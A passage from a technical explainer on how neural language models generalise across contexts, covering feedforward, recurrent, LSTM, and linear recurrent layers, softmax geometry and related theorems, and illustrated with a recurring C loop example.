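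These adjustments affect other contexts in two ways. A change to A affects another context in proportion to the inner product of the two contexts' joined lists, x · x′. This equals the sum of the inner products of the word vectors at matching positions. A change to e(four) affects every context with "four" anywhere in the window, because all positions use the same table of word vectors.

Something similar happens early in the training of transformers. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* that when a simplified transformer starts training from very small weights, its weights initially stay close to formulas built from three statistics of the text. One statistic measures how interchangeable two tokens are by comparing the tokens directly before them. In Cho's text, "four" comes before half of the occurrences of "teams" and all those of "groups",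 so the pair gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, before a weighting for frequency and a small correction. "Teams" and "are" have no preceding word in common, so they get zero. Im and colleagues found that the formulas closely matched the weights of a transformer trained on natural text, even beyond the early stage.

In large models, the output layer by itself may spread evidence too widely, because context vectors from different samples can point in similar directions. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the effect of a training step into the inner product of the context vectors and a part that comes from the lower layers. The paper studies reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for text it generated, but the same split applies to next-token training. The cosine of the angle between context vectors from different samples, which is 1 for vectors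 that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.

The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so no sampled pair had a negative inner product. Tomihari proves that under this condition, when a training step reinforces a token in one context, the change to the output layer raises that token's score more than any other token's in every other context. The size of the increase depends on the inner product, but Tomihari concludes that a model needs its lower layers to distinguish between contexts effectively.

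### Results on the Brown corpus and AP News

The 2003 experiments used two collections of English text. The first, the Brown corpus, contains 1,181,041 words from many kinds of writing. Bengio and colleagues trained on the first 800,000 words, used the next 200,000 to choose between models and tested on the rest. They merged words that occurred three times or fewer into one symbol, which left a vocabulary of 16,383. The second was Associated Press news from 1995 and 1996, with about 14 million words for training and about a million each for validation and testing.

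On the Brown corpus, the test perplexities were:

| Model | Words of context | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 3-gram | 2 | 323 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 4 | 321 |
| Class-based 3-gram, 500 classes | 2 | 312 |
| Class-based 5-gram, 500 classes | 4 | 312 |
| Network, 50 hidden numbers | 2 | 293 |
| Network, 50 hidden numbers | 4 | 279 |
| Network, 100 hidden numbers | 4 | 276 |
| The same network averaged with a 3-gram model | 4 | 252 |

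With two words of context, the network needed 0.09 fewer bits per word than the best count model in the table. It also made better use of a slightly longer context. Going from two words to four lowered the network's figure by another 0.07 bits, while the Kneser-Ney model improved by less than 0.01 bits and the class-based model did not improve.

The last row combines two models, so it is not quite a fair comparison. The network alone beat the best single count model by 0.18 bits, and the combination beat it by 0.31 bits. The combination was only slightly better than Goodman's best count model, but it needed just one simple 3-gram model besides the network.

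On the Associated Press text, a network with five words of context, again averaged with a 3-gram model, reached a perplexity of 109. The Kneser-Ney 5-gram model reached 117, a difference of 0.10 bits per word. Training made only five passes through the text, took about three weeks on 40 processors, and showed no sign of overfitting. Almost all of the computation went into the output scores, because each prediction required a score for every one of the 17,964 words in the vocabulary.

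In 2000, Bengio and colleagues tested whether word vectors had to be learned specifically to predict the next word. They counted how often each word occurred in about 9,000 common contexts of the Brown corpus and compressed the counts into 30 numbers per word. When they used these as fixed word vectors, the network's perplexity was 345.8, barely better than the 348 of a smoothed 3-gram model. When they let training adjust the vectors along with the rest of the network, perplexity fell to 265. Starting training from the compressed counts instead of random vectors improved the final result by less than 0.3%. The counts contained information about which words were alike, but compressed this way, they were little use for predicting the next word. A better way of compressing them might have narrowed the gap.

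The 2000 paper also discusses giving every short sequence of words its own learned vector. Such a model would have more capacity, but it would not "naturally generalize" between the many ways a word can be used. The paper's network generalises because it builds the vectors of different contexts from the same word vectors.

### Fixed positions

The Associated Press network used the last five words. After `a[` in the loop example, the loop variable's name is six tokens back, so a network with that window could not use it. Widening the window would help, but such a network has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about a token six places back does not automatically apply when the token is seven places back.

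An inserted token moves everything before it back by one place. If a C programmer writes `long int` instead of `int` in the loop header, only `for`, the opening bracket and any earlier code move. An insertion near the end of the context moves far more tokens. If the loop body begins with `++a[` instead of `a[`, to add one to an item of the array, the `++` moves the entire header.

Suppose the window is 14 tokens long and the inner product of two word vectors is 1 for identical tokens, 0.8 for two variable names and 0 for any other pair. After `a[`, this window reaches back to the first `i` or `j` in the header. The two loops have identical tokens at ten positions and different names at the other four (`i` against `j` three times and `N` against `M` once), so the sum over matching positions, x · x′, is 10 + 4 × 0.8 = 13.2. If we compare the `i` loop with the same loop plus `++`, only `a` and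 `[` line up, and the sum is 2. By this measure, a loop with different names is much more similar to the `i` loop than the same loop with one extra token is. A back-off model has the same difficulty with the extra token, because the two versions share only their last two tokens.

The network can still learn to predict the same name in both cases, because the word vectors are the same at every position. But it needs examples of each arrangement to learn suitable weights for it in A.

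In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) tested how far modern methods could overcome such limits. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the original design had a validation perplexity of 216. A version with 16 layers, a wider window and better training methods reached 41.9, and adding a summary of the words before the window reduced this to 31.7. A transformer of the same size reached 25.0.

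When Sun and Iyyer removed the updated network's summary of earlier words and limited both models to fewer than 20 tokens of context, it was better than the transformer. With longer contexts, its perplexity levelled off at around 40 while the transformer's continued to fall. On LAMBADA, a test in which predicting the last word requires a long context, the updated network got 0.4% of the words right even with its summary, against 30.6% for the transformer. On ordinary passages from the same source, the updated network got 30.5% right and the transformer 35.8%. Recurrent networks avoid the fixed window by reading one token at a time and using the same weights at every step.

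## How a recurrent network carries a context of any length

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described a simple recurrent network that receives, at each step, the next item of a sequence and a copy of its own hidden values from the previous step. Earlier items can therefore affect later predictions without taking up a position in the input. In one experiment, Elman put the letters b, d and g in random order and replaced them with "ba", "dii" and "guuu". After 200 passes through such a sequence, a network with 20 hidden values predicted the vowels of a new sequence well. It also predicted when a consonant was due, though not which one. A model that used only the last letter could not do this, because a "u" may or may not be the last in its group, so the hidden values had to record how many had gone by.

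### The update rule

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, applied Elman's design to words. When the network reads the token wₜ, it computes a new context vector, the hidden state hₜ, from the token's word vector and the previous hidden state:

hₜ = σ(e(wₜ) + W hₜ₋₁)

Here W is a square table of weights, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The network then computes the next-token distribution from hₜ with output vectors and a softmax, as Bengio's network does. Substituting the formula into itself gives

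hₜ = σ(e(wₜ) + W σ(e(wₜ₋₁) + W σ(e(wₜ₋₂) + …))),

so every earlier token has some effect on hₜ. A longer context needs more updates but no more weights. With 250 hidden numbers, W has 62,500 weights whether the context has five tokens or 5,000.

Mikolov and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 6.4 million words of newspaper text. The best single network had a perplexity of 171, against 221 for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model trained on the same text, a difference of 0.37 bits per word. The network's ability to use longer contexts and the similarities it learned between contexts may both have contributed to this difference.

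### What the state must keep in the two loops

For the `i` loop, the state has to carry different information for the brace after the header and for the index after `a[`.

| After reading | Needed for the brace | Needed for the index variable |
|---|---|---|
| `for (` | A loop header is open, one bracket deep | Nothing yet |
| `int i` | The same | The name `i`, as the loop's variable |
| `= N ; i >= 0 ; i --` | The same | Still `i`, and not `N` |
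| `)` | The header has just closed | `i` |
| `{` | Nothing more | `i` |
| `a [` | – | `i`, and the fact that an index is due |

A recurrent network can improve on back-off when the next token depends on bracket depth. In the header `for(int i=f(n--); i>=0; i--)`, the tokens `--` and `)` occur together twice, followed first by a semicolon and then by a brace. A 3-gram model predicts from only those two tokens, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, but a recurrent network can if its state keeps track of open brackets.

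To predict the index variable, the network has to preserve its name in the state. The last `i` in the header comes five updates before the prediction, and the declaration `int i` comes 13 before. If the loop body begins with `++a[`, the network makes one more update with the same W, so whatever it has learned about preserving a name also applies to the extra step.

Unlike a count table, a recurrent network can also represent the general rule that the loop's own variable probably comes next. Suppose that after `a[`, part of the state equals M e(i), where M is a fixed table of weights. The score of each token v then includes u(v) · M e(i). If training makes u(v) · M e(v) large for every variable name v, and u(v) · M e(w) small when v and w are different names, M raises the score of whichever name the state has kept. The rule still fails for names outside the network's vocabulary or too rare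 in its training text to have useful vectors.

### Why long reach is hard to learn

Whether training finds such weights is another matter. Backpropagation through time passes the prediction error back through the updates, to work out how the network should have changed its earlier states. Each update from step j−1 to step j contributes a matrix

Jⱼ = Dⱼ W,

where Dⱼ holds the slopes of σ at that step. To get from step t back to step k, training multiplies t − k of these matrices together. The same matrices determine how a small change in the state at step k affects the state at step t, as *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out. A network that quickly loses information about a token therefore also gets little training signal to keep it.

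The slope of σ is never more than 1/4. If W at most doubles the length of any vector, each step multiplies the signal by at most 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The signal from the index prediction shrinks to at most 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 of its original size at the last `i` in the header, and to at most 0.5¹³ ≈ 0.0001 at the declaration. The much larger signals from nearby tokens then determine most of what the network learns.

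With larger weights, the product can grow exponentially instead. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) shows that the signal must vanish if the largest eigenvalue of W (a measure of how much W stretches vectors over many steps) is small enough. A large eigenvalue is necessary for the signal to explode, but does not guarantee it. Explosions are easier to deal with than vanishing signals, since the training program can cap the size of each step.

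The squashing function σ is only one reason for short reach. *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* (2021) finds that, in a simplified model of training, gradient descent favours short contexts even in recurrent networks without this function.

In 2010, Mikolov and colleagues adjusted the weights using only the error at the current step, so their networks got no training signal from earlier steps. Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model* that such a network can remember older information, but "more by luck than by design". When they passed the error back through several steps, perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 137 to 123, a reduction of 0.16 bits per word. Four or five steps were enough. Mikolov and colleagues had already doubted in 2010 that simple recurrent networks could capture truly long contexts, since adding a cache model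 still improved the networks' predictions.

### The LSTM's gates and cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). Their network, the LSTM, has a second vector c, called the cell, which the network changes mainly by addition. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set out the usual modern version. Let z be the word vector of the new token joined to the previous context vector hₜ₋₁. The network computes four vectors from z, each with its own table of weights:

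inₜ = σ(A₁z), fₜ = σ(A₂z), outₜ = σ(A₃z), gₜ = tanh(A₄z)

It then updates the cell and the context vector, multiplying number by number:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + inₜ × gₜ

hₜ = outₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The vector gₜ contains new values between −1 and 1 that the network could store. The input gate inₜ determines how much of each new value the network adds to the cell. The forget gate fₜ determines how much of each old value stays, from none at 0 to all at 1. The output gate outₜ determines how much of the cell appears in the context vector, where it can affect the next prediction. The 1997 version had no forget gate, so old values always stayed in full.

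Along the direct path from cₜ₋₁ to cₜ, the error signal is multiplied only by fₜ, not by W or the slope of σ. If the forget gate stays at 0.98, then 0.98¹³ ≈ 0.77 of the signal from the index prediction reaches the declaration, compared with 0.0001 in the simple network above. The signal also takes other paths through the gates, where it can still shrink quickly. The 1997 paper reported that LSTMs could learn to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. A forget gate of 0.98 would be too low for that, since 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ is about two billionths.

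The output gate lets an LSTM treat the loops alike for one prediction and differently for the other. Suppose one number in the cell distinguishes `i` from `j`. At the declaration, the new value g is 0.9 for `i` and −0.9 for `j`, and the input gate is 0.95. The input gate then stays shut and the forget gate stays at 0.98. The output gate is 0.05 at the end of the header and 0.95 after `a[`. (The numbers are invented.)

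| Prediction | Cell, `i` loop | Cell, `j` loop | Context vector, `i` loop | Context vector, `j` loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brace | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Index variable | 0.66 | −0.66 | 0.55 | −0.55 |

The two context vectors are nearly equal in this coordinate when the network predicts the brace, but far apart when it predicts the index. The cell holds the name throughout. A real network would need many numbers to distinguish all the names in its vocabulary.

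### Similarity before any training

The shrinking that limits a simple network's reach also makes some of its context vectors similar without any training. Suppose two contexts share their last k tokens but differ before them. Write F(h) for the state that the network reaches from state h by reading one of the shared tokens. Suppose also that for any two states h and h′,

distance from F(h) to F(h′) ≤ s × distance from h to h′,

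where s is below 1 and is the same for every token. After one shared token, the two states are at most s times as far apart as before. The next token shrinks this distance by at least the same factor again, and so on, so after k shared tokens

final distance ≤ sᵏ × initial distance.

In the simple network, s is the largest slope of σ times the most W can stretch a vector. Each hidden number is between 0 and 1, so two states with 16 numbers are at most 4 apart. With s = 0.5, they are less than 0.004 apart after ten shared tokens. In *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén derive this bound and use it to prove that a model with a limited window can match such a network to any desired accuracy if its window is long enough.

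People usually start training from small random weights, which tend to put s below 1. So even an untrained network gives similar vectors to contexts with the same ending, much as a back-off model shares counts between them.

To estimate roughly how far apart the two loop headers' vectors are, suppose W rotates vectors, W and σ together shrink them by a factor of exactly s, and the word vectors are random. A mismatch m tokens before the end then increases the squared distance between two contexts' vectors by an amount proportional to s²ᵐ. The headers differ 2, 6, 8 and 10 tokens before the closing bracket. With s = 0.5, their vectors are 0.22 times as far apart as those of two 14-token contexts that differ at every token.

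The apparent generalisation from `j` to `i` comes almost entirely from the shared `--` and `)`. The ratio would be 0.25 even if the contexts differed everywhere else. With s = 0.95, the corresponding figures are 0.52 and 0.87, so an untrained network then gets some similarity from matching tokens beyond the first mismatch, which back-off cannot use.

Neither kind of closeness is learned, so a test of learned similarity needs an untrained network as a control. If a trained network places the two headers at a fifth of the usual distance, that is little evidence of learning unless the same network placed them further apart before training.

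In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková measured how well an untrained network's states could predict the next symbol. They ran a training sequence through a network with 16 hidden units and random weights, sorted its states into as many as 300 clusters, and counted which symbols followed each cluster. They compared the predictions from these counts with those of a fully trained network and of n-gram models that vary the length of their context.

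One of their sequences recorded changes in the brightness of a laser. The other consisted of nested strings such as 122443, in which every 1 is matched by a later 3 and every 2 by a later 4, with the matching symbols in reverse order. Both sequences used four symbols. The table gives approximate cross-entropies in bits per symbol, converted from the paper's base-4 logarithms.

| Model | Laser | Nested strings |
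|---|---|---|
| Variable-length n-gram model | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Clusters from the untrained network | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| Trained network | 0.28 | 1.04 |

On the laser sequence, the untrained network's clusters beat the best n-gram model, and training improved on them by only 0.06 bits. On the nested strings, where a symbol may depend on one much further back, training improved the result by 0.32 bits. The lowest achievable figure for these strings was about 0.95. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained recurrent network with both the untrained network's clusters and the best n-gram model.

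### What trained LSTMs used

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied how far back LSTMs use their context. They trained three-layer LSTMs on the Treebank and on WikiText-2, whose training set contains about two million words of Wikipedia articles. They shortened, shuffled or replaced parts of the context at test time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

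Cutting the context to the last 150 tokens on the Treebank, or 250 on WikiText-2, raised perplexity by only 1%. This is an average over words that differed widely in how much context they needed. Predictions of determiners such as "the" used only about the last ten tokens, while infrequent words needed more than 200.

Shuffling the words within a 20-token stretch made the LSTMs' predictions much worse only if the stretch was among the last 20 tokens. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing those words with random text did. Beyond 50 tokens, the LSTMs apparently kept some information about which words had occurred, but not about their order.

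Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether the LSTMs copied words from the context. For words that had occurred earlier, they removed either every earlier occurrence of the word or all text more than 50 tokens back. On the Treebank, perplexity rose by these amounts:

| Where the word had occurred | Its earlier occurrences removed | All distant text removed |
|---|---|---|
| In the last 50 tokens | 9% | 3.5% |
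| Only further back | 2% | 12% |

The particular occurrence of a word mattered most when the word was nearby and hardly mattered when it was distant, where the LSTMs relied on the general subject of the text. In the loop example, this suggests that an LSTM can use a name from six tokens back but may have lost it after a loop body of 100 tokens. However, the experiment used English prose, and code repeats names more often.

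These percentages are upper limits on the value of the missing information, because the LSTMs had never trained on altered contexts. With only 13 tokens of context, perplexity on the Treebank rose by 25%. It rose by about 8% when Chelba and colleagues trained their networks on short contexts, and they estimated that an LSTM uses 9 to 13 words of context.

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and of the Linux kernel's source code (6.2 million), and looked at individual numbers in the cell. One number was high at the start of each line and fell steadily until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an `if` statement, and one grew with the indentation of the code.

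The cell that tracks quotation marks stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training had passed errors back only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. An untrained LSTM could not hold a value that long. Its weights started between −0.08 and 0.08, which puts the forget gates close to 0.5, so a cell would lose all but a millionth of its value within 20 characters. After training, some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time.

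Karpathy and colleagues picked these examples because they were easy to interpret. They did not change the numbers to see whether the predictions changed, so the network may also have stored the same information elsewhere. *LSTMVis* (2016) describes similar behaviour in an LSTM trained on artificial strings with up to four levels of nested brackets, where the hidden values changed mainly at the brackets.

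A comparison with an n-gram model gives better evidence of how far back a recurrent network can use context. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the kernel code by distance from their opening braces. They then compared the probabilities that an LSTM and a Kneser-Ney model using the last 20 characters gave to these braces. At distances up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Its advantage increased until the distance reached about 60 characters and then slowly declined, while the n-gram model's performance stayed roughly constant beyond 20. Over all characters, the best LSTMs had 5.5% lower cross-entropy than the n-gram model on the code and 9.5% lower on the novel. The n-gram model took up 3 gigabytes and the largest networks 11 megabytes.

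The LSTMs were poor at reusing unfamiliar words. If one failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time, it almost always made nearly the same errors at the next occurrence. About 6% of the best LSTM's errors on the novel were in words or parts of words that had appeared earlier in the text. A loop with a new variable name presents the same difficulty. The network needs very little information to remember that the loop is open, but much more to remember how to spell the variable.

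### Recurrent layers in 2025 and 2026

An LSTM has to finish each update before it starts the next, because its gates depend on hₜ₋₁. This makes training on long texts slow. Most newer recurrent layers compute their gates only from the layer's input at the current position. They also store a table of numbers S instead of a single vector. A simple version is

Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

readₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

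The layer computes the forget factor a, the key k, the value v and the query q from its current input. The product k vᵀ is a table whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number of k times the c-th number of v. If no stored values fade, reading with q returns the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the inner product of its key with q. In the loop example, the layer could store the name `i` under a key for "current loop variable" and retrieve it after `a[`.

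Since S now changes linearly, two updates combine into one of the same form. If each update multiplies S by a and adds a table B, two updates in a row change S to a₂a₁S + (a₂B₁ + B₂). A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results, and process a whole training text in parallel.

The main designs are variations on this update. Early state-space models used the same forget factors for every token, and Mamba made them depend on the token. Gated linear attention gives each row of the table its own factor. The xLSTM has one type of cell with a matrix memory and exponential input gates, and another that keeps the LSTM's dependence on the previous state.

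Gated DeltaNet changes how the layer writes. Suppose a program has an `i` loop followed by a `j` loop, and the layer stores both names under the same key. The simple update adds the values, so a later read returns a mixture of `i` and `j`. DeltaNet's update first subtracts what the table currently returns for that key. For a key of length 1, with the write at full strength and no fading, it is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀ kₜ)ᵀ,

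and a read with the same key then returns only `j`.

Even without training, these layers make contexts that end in the same tokens more similar. If two contexts share their last k tokens, a first layer with the simple update makes the same changes for both, so the final difference between their tables is exactly the difference before those tokens multiplied by all k forget factors. The difference fades slowly when the factors are near 1, but tests of learned similarity still need an untrained network as a control.

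A state of fixed size also has limited room. If the keys have 128 numbers, at most 128 of them can be at right angles to one another, and with more keys than that, a read for one key must also return parts of other values. With random keys the problem starts earlier. After n other writes with values of equal size, the unwanted part of a read is typically √(n/128) times as large as the wanted value, so it is half as large after 32 writes and equally large after 128. Training can produce better keys and a layer that discards what is no longer needed, but the layer must discard details before the later text shows which ones matter. A variable name from thousands of tokens earlier may be gone by the time the program uses it again.

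Many current models therefore combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which keep a separate entry for every token in the context. Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next, both from 2025, have one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. The recurrent layers use a fixed amount of memory, while the attention layers use more with each token.

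## Why contexts with similar continuations get similar vectors

The networks described so far compute the context vector h(c) in different ways, but they all turn it into predictions by applying a softmax to the scores s(v, c) = u(v) · h(c) + b(v). This step alone limits how the distance between two context vectors can relate to the difference between their predictions.

### What the softmax requires

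Suppose that no output vector is longer than M, and that the vectors of two contexts c and c′ are a distance d apart. The score of v differs between the contexts by u(v) · (h(c) − h(c′)), because the constant b(v) cancels. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so no score differs by more than Md. In natural logarithms, the log-probability of v is

log P(v | c) = s(v, c) − log Σₖ exp(s(k, c)).

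If no score changes by more than Md, the sum changes by a factor of at most exp(Md), so its logarithm also changes by at most Md. Together, the two terms give

|log P(v | c) − log P(v | c′)| ≤ 2Md.

In the "three groups" example, the vectors of "three" and "four" are 0.14 apart and the longest output vector has length 2.83, so no word's log-probability can differ by more than 0.80 between the two. The largest actual difference is 0.51, for "are", which has probability 0.032 after "three" and 0.019 after "four".

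Contexts with close vectors must therefore get similar predictions. The bound also gives a minimum distance between the vectors of contexts whose predictions differ. Suppose a network gives `i` a probability of 0.8 after `a[` in the `i` loop and 0.02 in the `j` loop. The log-probabilities differ by 3.7, so if no output vector is longer than 5, the two context vectors are at least 0.37 apart. If the network gives the brace a probability of 0.95 after one header and 0.90 after the other, the minimum distance is only 0.005.

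Now suppose that two contexts give every token exactly the same probability. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores, since the logarithm of the sum cancels. For every pair of tokens v and w, equal predictions therefore require

(u(v) − u(w)) · (h(c) − h(c′)) = 0.

The difference between the two context vectors must be at right angles to every difference between two output vectors. If the output-vector differences span the whole space, the context vectors must be identical, because only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. Otherwise, the context vectors can differ by any amount in the directions at right angles to all the output-vector differences, since this doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

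Covering n directions takes at least n + 1 tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that a model like GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers per vector. In a network whose only outputs are yes and no, by contrast, the output depends on the vector along only one direction.

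When two contexts have nearly equal predictions, their vectors can differ more than if the predictions were exactly equal. How much a change in a vector affects the predictions depends on its direction as well as its size. In the "three groups" example, moving a context vector by (0.25, 1) multiplies the odds of "teams" against "groups" by 1.65 and leaves the odds of "teams" against "are" unchanged. Moving it the same distance along the first coordinate multiplies the odds of "teams" against "are" by about 62.

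### Contexts followed by the same tokens

These two results describe networks that already make certain predictions. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) study what training produces if it continues until a network fits its training text as well as possible. They list the distinct contexts in the text and count how often each token followed each context. They then replace the encoder, the part of the network that computes context vectors, with one vector per context that training can set to anything. A small penalty discourages long vectors. They let this penalty shrink to zero as a stand-in for ever longer training, though they have not proved that the two are equivalent here.

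The scores must reproduce how often each token followed a context. If "he" followed 70% of the time and "she" 30%, the score of "he" must be higher by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A token that never followed should have a probability of zero, but a softmax gives zero only to a score infinitely far below the others. Training can therefore keep widening the gap between tokens that followed and tokens that didn't, long after it has matched the frequencies.

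Zhao and colleagues prove that if the vectors have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, the table of scores splits into two parts at right angles to each other. One part settles at finite values that reproduce the frequencies exactly. The other grows without limit, and its direction depends only on which tokens followed each context, not how often. It points towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those in which all of a context's followers have equal scores, at least 1 above the score of any other token. The nuclear norm is a measure of size that tends to be lower for tables built from a few repeated patterns.

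The growing part of each vector eventually dominates, so the vectors of contexts with the same set of followers come to point in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how the model can still predict how often each follower occurs. Context A is followed by "he" 70% of the time and by "she" 30%, and these percentages are swapped for context B. The output vectors are (1, 0.5) for "he", (1, −0.5) for "she" and (0, 0) for every other token. The vector of A is (R, 0.85) and that of B is (R, −0.85), and training increases R.

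| R | Odds of "he" against any one non-follower, in A | Cosine between A and B | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 227 | 0.94 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 34,000 | 0.99 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 740 million | 0.996 | 1.69 |

The second coordinate never changes, so "he" stays 2.3 times as likely as "she" in A and "she" 2.3 times as likely as "he" in B. The vectors turn towards each other, but they get no closer. (In the full theory, the output vectors grow as well.)

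Full collapse requires identical sets of followers. When the sets only partly overlap, Zhao and colleagues approximate how similar the context vectors will be. For each context, they list a 1 for every token that followed it and a 0 for every other token. They then subtract each list's average from its entries and take the cosine between the lists. With a vocabulary of 104 and three followers per context, the cosine is 0.66 for two contexts that share two followers, 0.31 if they share one, and −0.03 if they share none.

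In a follow-up paper, *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) study the order in which these similarities develop. The context vectors and output vectors together break the table of followers down into components, each of which contrasts one group of contexts and words with another. For a simplified loss, Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive that training learns the largest components first. In their toy dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the largest component separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. On this account, a network first learns broad similarities between contexts and then refines them.

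To test the theory on a real network, Zhao and colleagues took frequent five-word contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The dataset had 104 word types, about 400 distinct contexts and about 3,050 examples. They trained a 4-layer transformer with 128 numbers per vector until its loss was within roughly 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. They compared the cosines between its context vectors with the cosines from the free-vector model, the theory's exact solution and the approximation from shared followers. All four had visibly the same pattern. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had closely aligned vectors. These contexts end in different words, so a back-off model would share no counts between them.

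A larger test used a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories, which contained about 100,000 distinct contexts. The exact solution required too much computation, but the approximation still worked well. Contexts with identical followers had closely aligned vectors, while those with no shared followers had vectors with low cosine similarity.

Both tests used vocabularies smaller than the number of coordinates in a vector, whereas GPT-2's vocabulary has many times more tokens than its vectors have coordinates. Training in both tests also continued until the loss could hardly fall any further, and Zhao and colleagues say current large models are not trained that far.

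Stopping training earlier may be an advantage. Many long contexts occur only once, so each has a single recorded next token, which may be there by accident. Suppose most loop headers in some training code occur once and are followed by a brace, but one is followed by a comment. The theory predicts that, with enough training, the vectors for all the headers followed by a brace will point in one direction and the vector for the header followed by a comment in another, even if the loops are otherwise alike.

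### Contexts outside the training text

The theory also lets the vector of each training context vary freely, so it does not determine the vectors of contexts outside the training set. A network that stored one vector for each training context and returned zeros for everything else could satisfy every theorem above and still do no better on new contexts than an unsmoothed count table. The list of contexts also has no internal structure, so it records the `i` and `j` headers as different entries but not that they agree at ten positions.

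The vector of a new context depends on the encoder. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) explains why generalising to new contexts is difficult by comparing token sequences with points in space. If the function to be learned is smooth, an observation at one point can be evidence about nearby points. Token sequences have no built-in distance, so an observation about one sequence isn't direct evidence about any other. Word vectors can supply distances, as in Bengio and colleagues' smoothness argument, provided that similar words have close vectors and the encoder's output changes gradually with them.

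Wang proves a theorem about the first condition. If a model predicts accurately, the distances between its word vectors track differences between the contexts in which the words occur.

For a word v, let P(c | v) be the share of its occurrences that come after the context c. Wang compares two words by the Hellinger distance H, where

H² = 1 − Σ_c √(P(c | v) × P(c | w)).

H is 0 if the two words occur after the same contexts in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no contexts in common. For example, if one word occurs equally often after two contexts and the other word's occurrences are split 80 to 20 between them, H² is 0.05.

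The proof starts from Bayes' rule, P(c | v) = P(v | c) × P(c) / P(v). A model that accurately predicts words from contexts therefore gives accurate values of P(c | v), at least for frequent words. With a softmax, the model's P(c | v) is proportional to exp(u(v) · h(c)) times a factor that is the same for every word. Words with equal output vectors therefore have equal distributions over contexts, and the further apart two words' output vectors are, the less their distributions overlap.

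Let D be the distance between the vectors of two words and p the frequency of the rarer one. Let ε be the model's average prediction error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the number of extra bits per token that the model needs compared with perfect prediction, here in natural-logarithm units. Then

√(1 − exp(−α²D²/8)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−β²D²/8)) + √(ε/p).

The constants α and β are lower and upper limits on the standard deviation of the context vectors along the directions in which word vectors differ. The theorem assumes a softmax over plain inner products, without the constants b(v). It also needs α to be above zero, because if the context vectors hardly vary in some direction, two word vectors can be far apart in that direction with little effect on the predictions. β is finite whenever the context vectors are bounded.

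The error term makes the theorem weak for rare words. If ε is 0.0001, the term is 0.1 for a word that makes up one token in 100. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000, the term is 1, and the theorem implies nothing, since H is always between 0 and 1. Most variable names in a large body of code are rarer than that.

Wang tested the prediction on an artificial language with 48 tokens in 16 groups of three. Tokens in the same group were interchangeable, though some were more frequent than others. The next token depended on the previous three, and each context allowed 18 of the 48. With only 110,592 possible contexts, Wang could calculate every probability exactly. Wang then trained small transformers with 16 numbers per vector on 500,000 examples, without any information about the groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the squared distance between the groups' average word vectors had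 a rank correlation of 0.79 with H², where 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order. The match improved as the prediction error fell.

The theorem alone cannot explain this result. The networks' lowest error was 0.074, which gives an error term of about 1.9 for a token of average frequency (one in 48). That is far too large for the bounds to be informative. Word vectors in this small language followed the words' contexts much more closely than the theorem guarantees.

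The theorem is about output vectors, but a network computes a new context's vector from input word vectors. Wang's transformers used the same word vectors for input and output, as many language models do. What a network learns about predicting "cat" and "dog" can then affect the vectors it computes for contexts containing those words. Sharing vectors can also create the conflict Goodman found with "a" and "an". Accurate prediction requires the two words to have similar vectors, so the encoder has to magnify a small difference between them to predict what follows each word.

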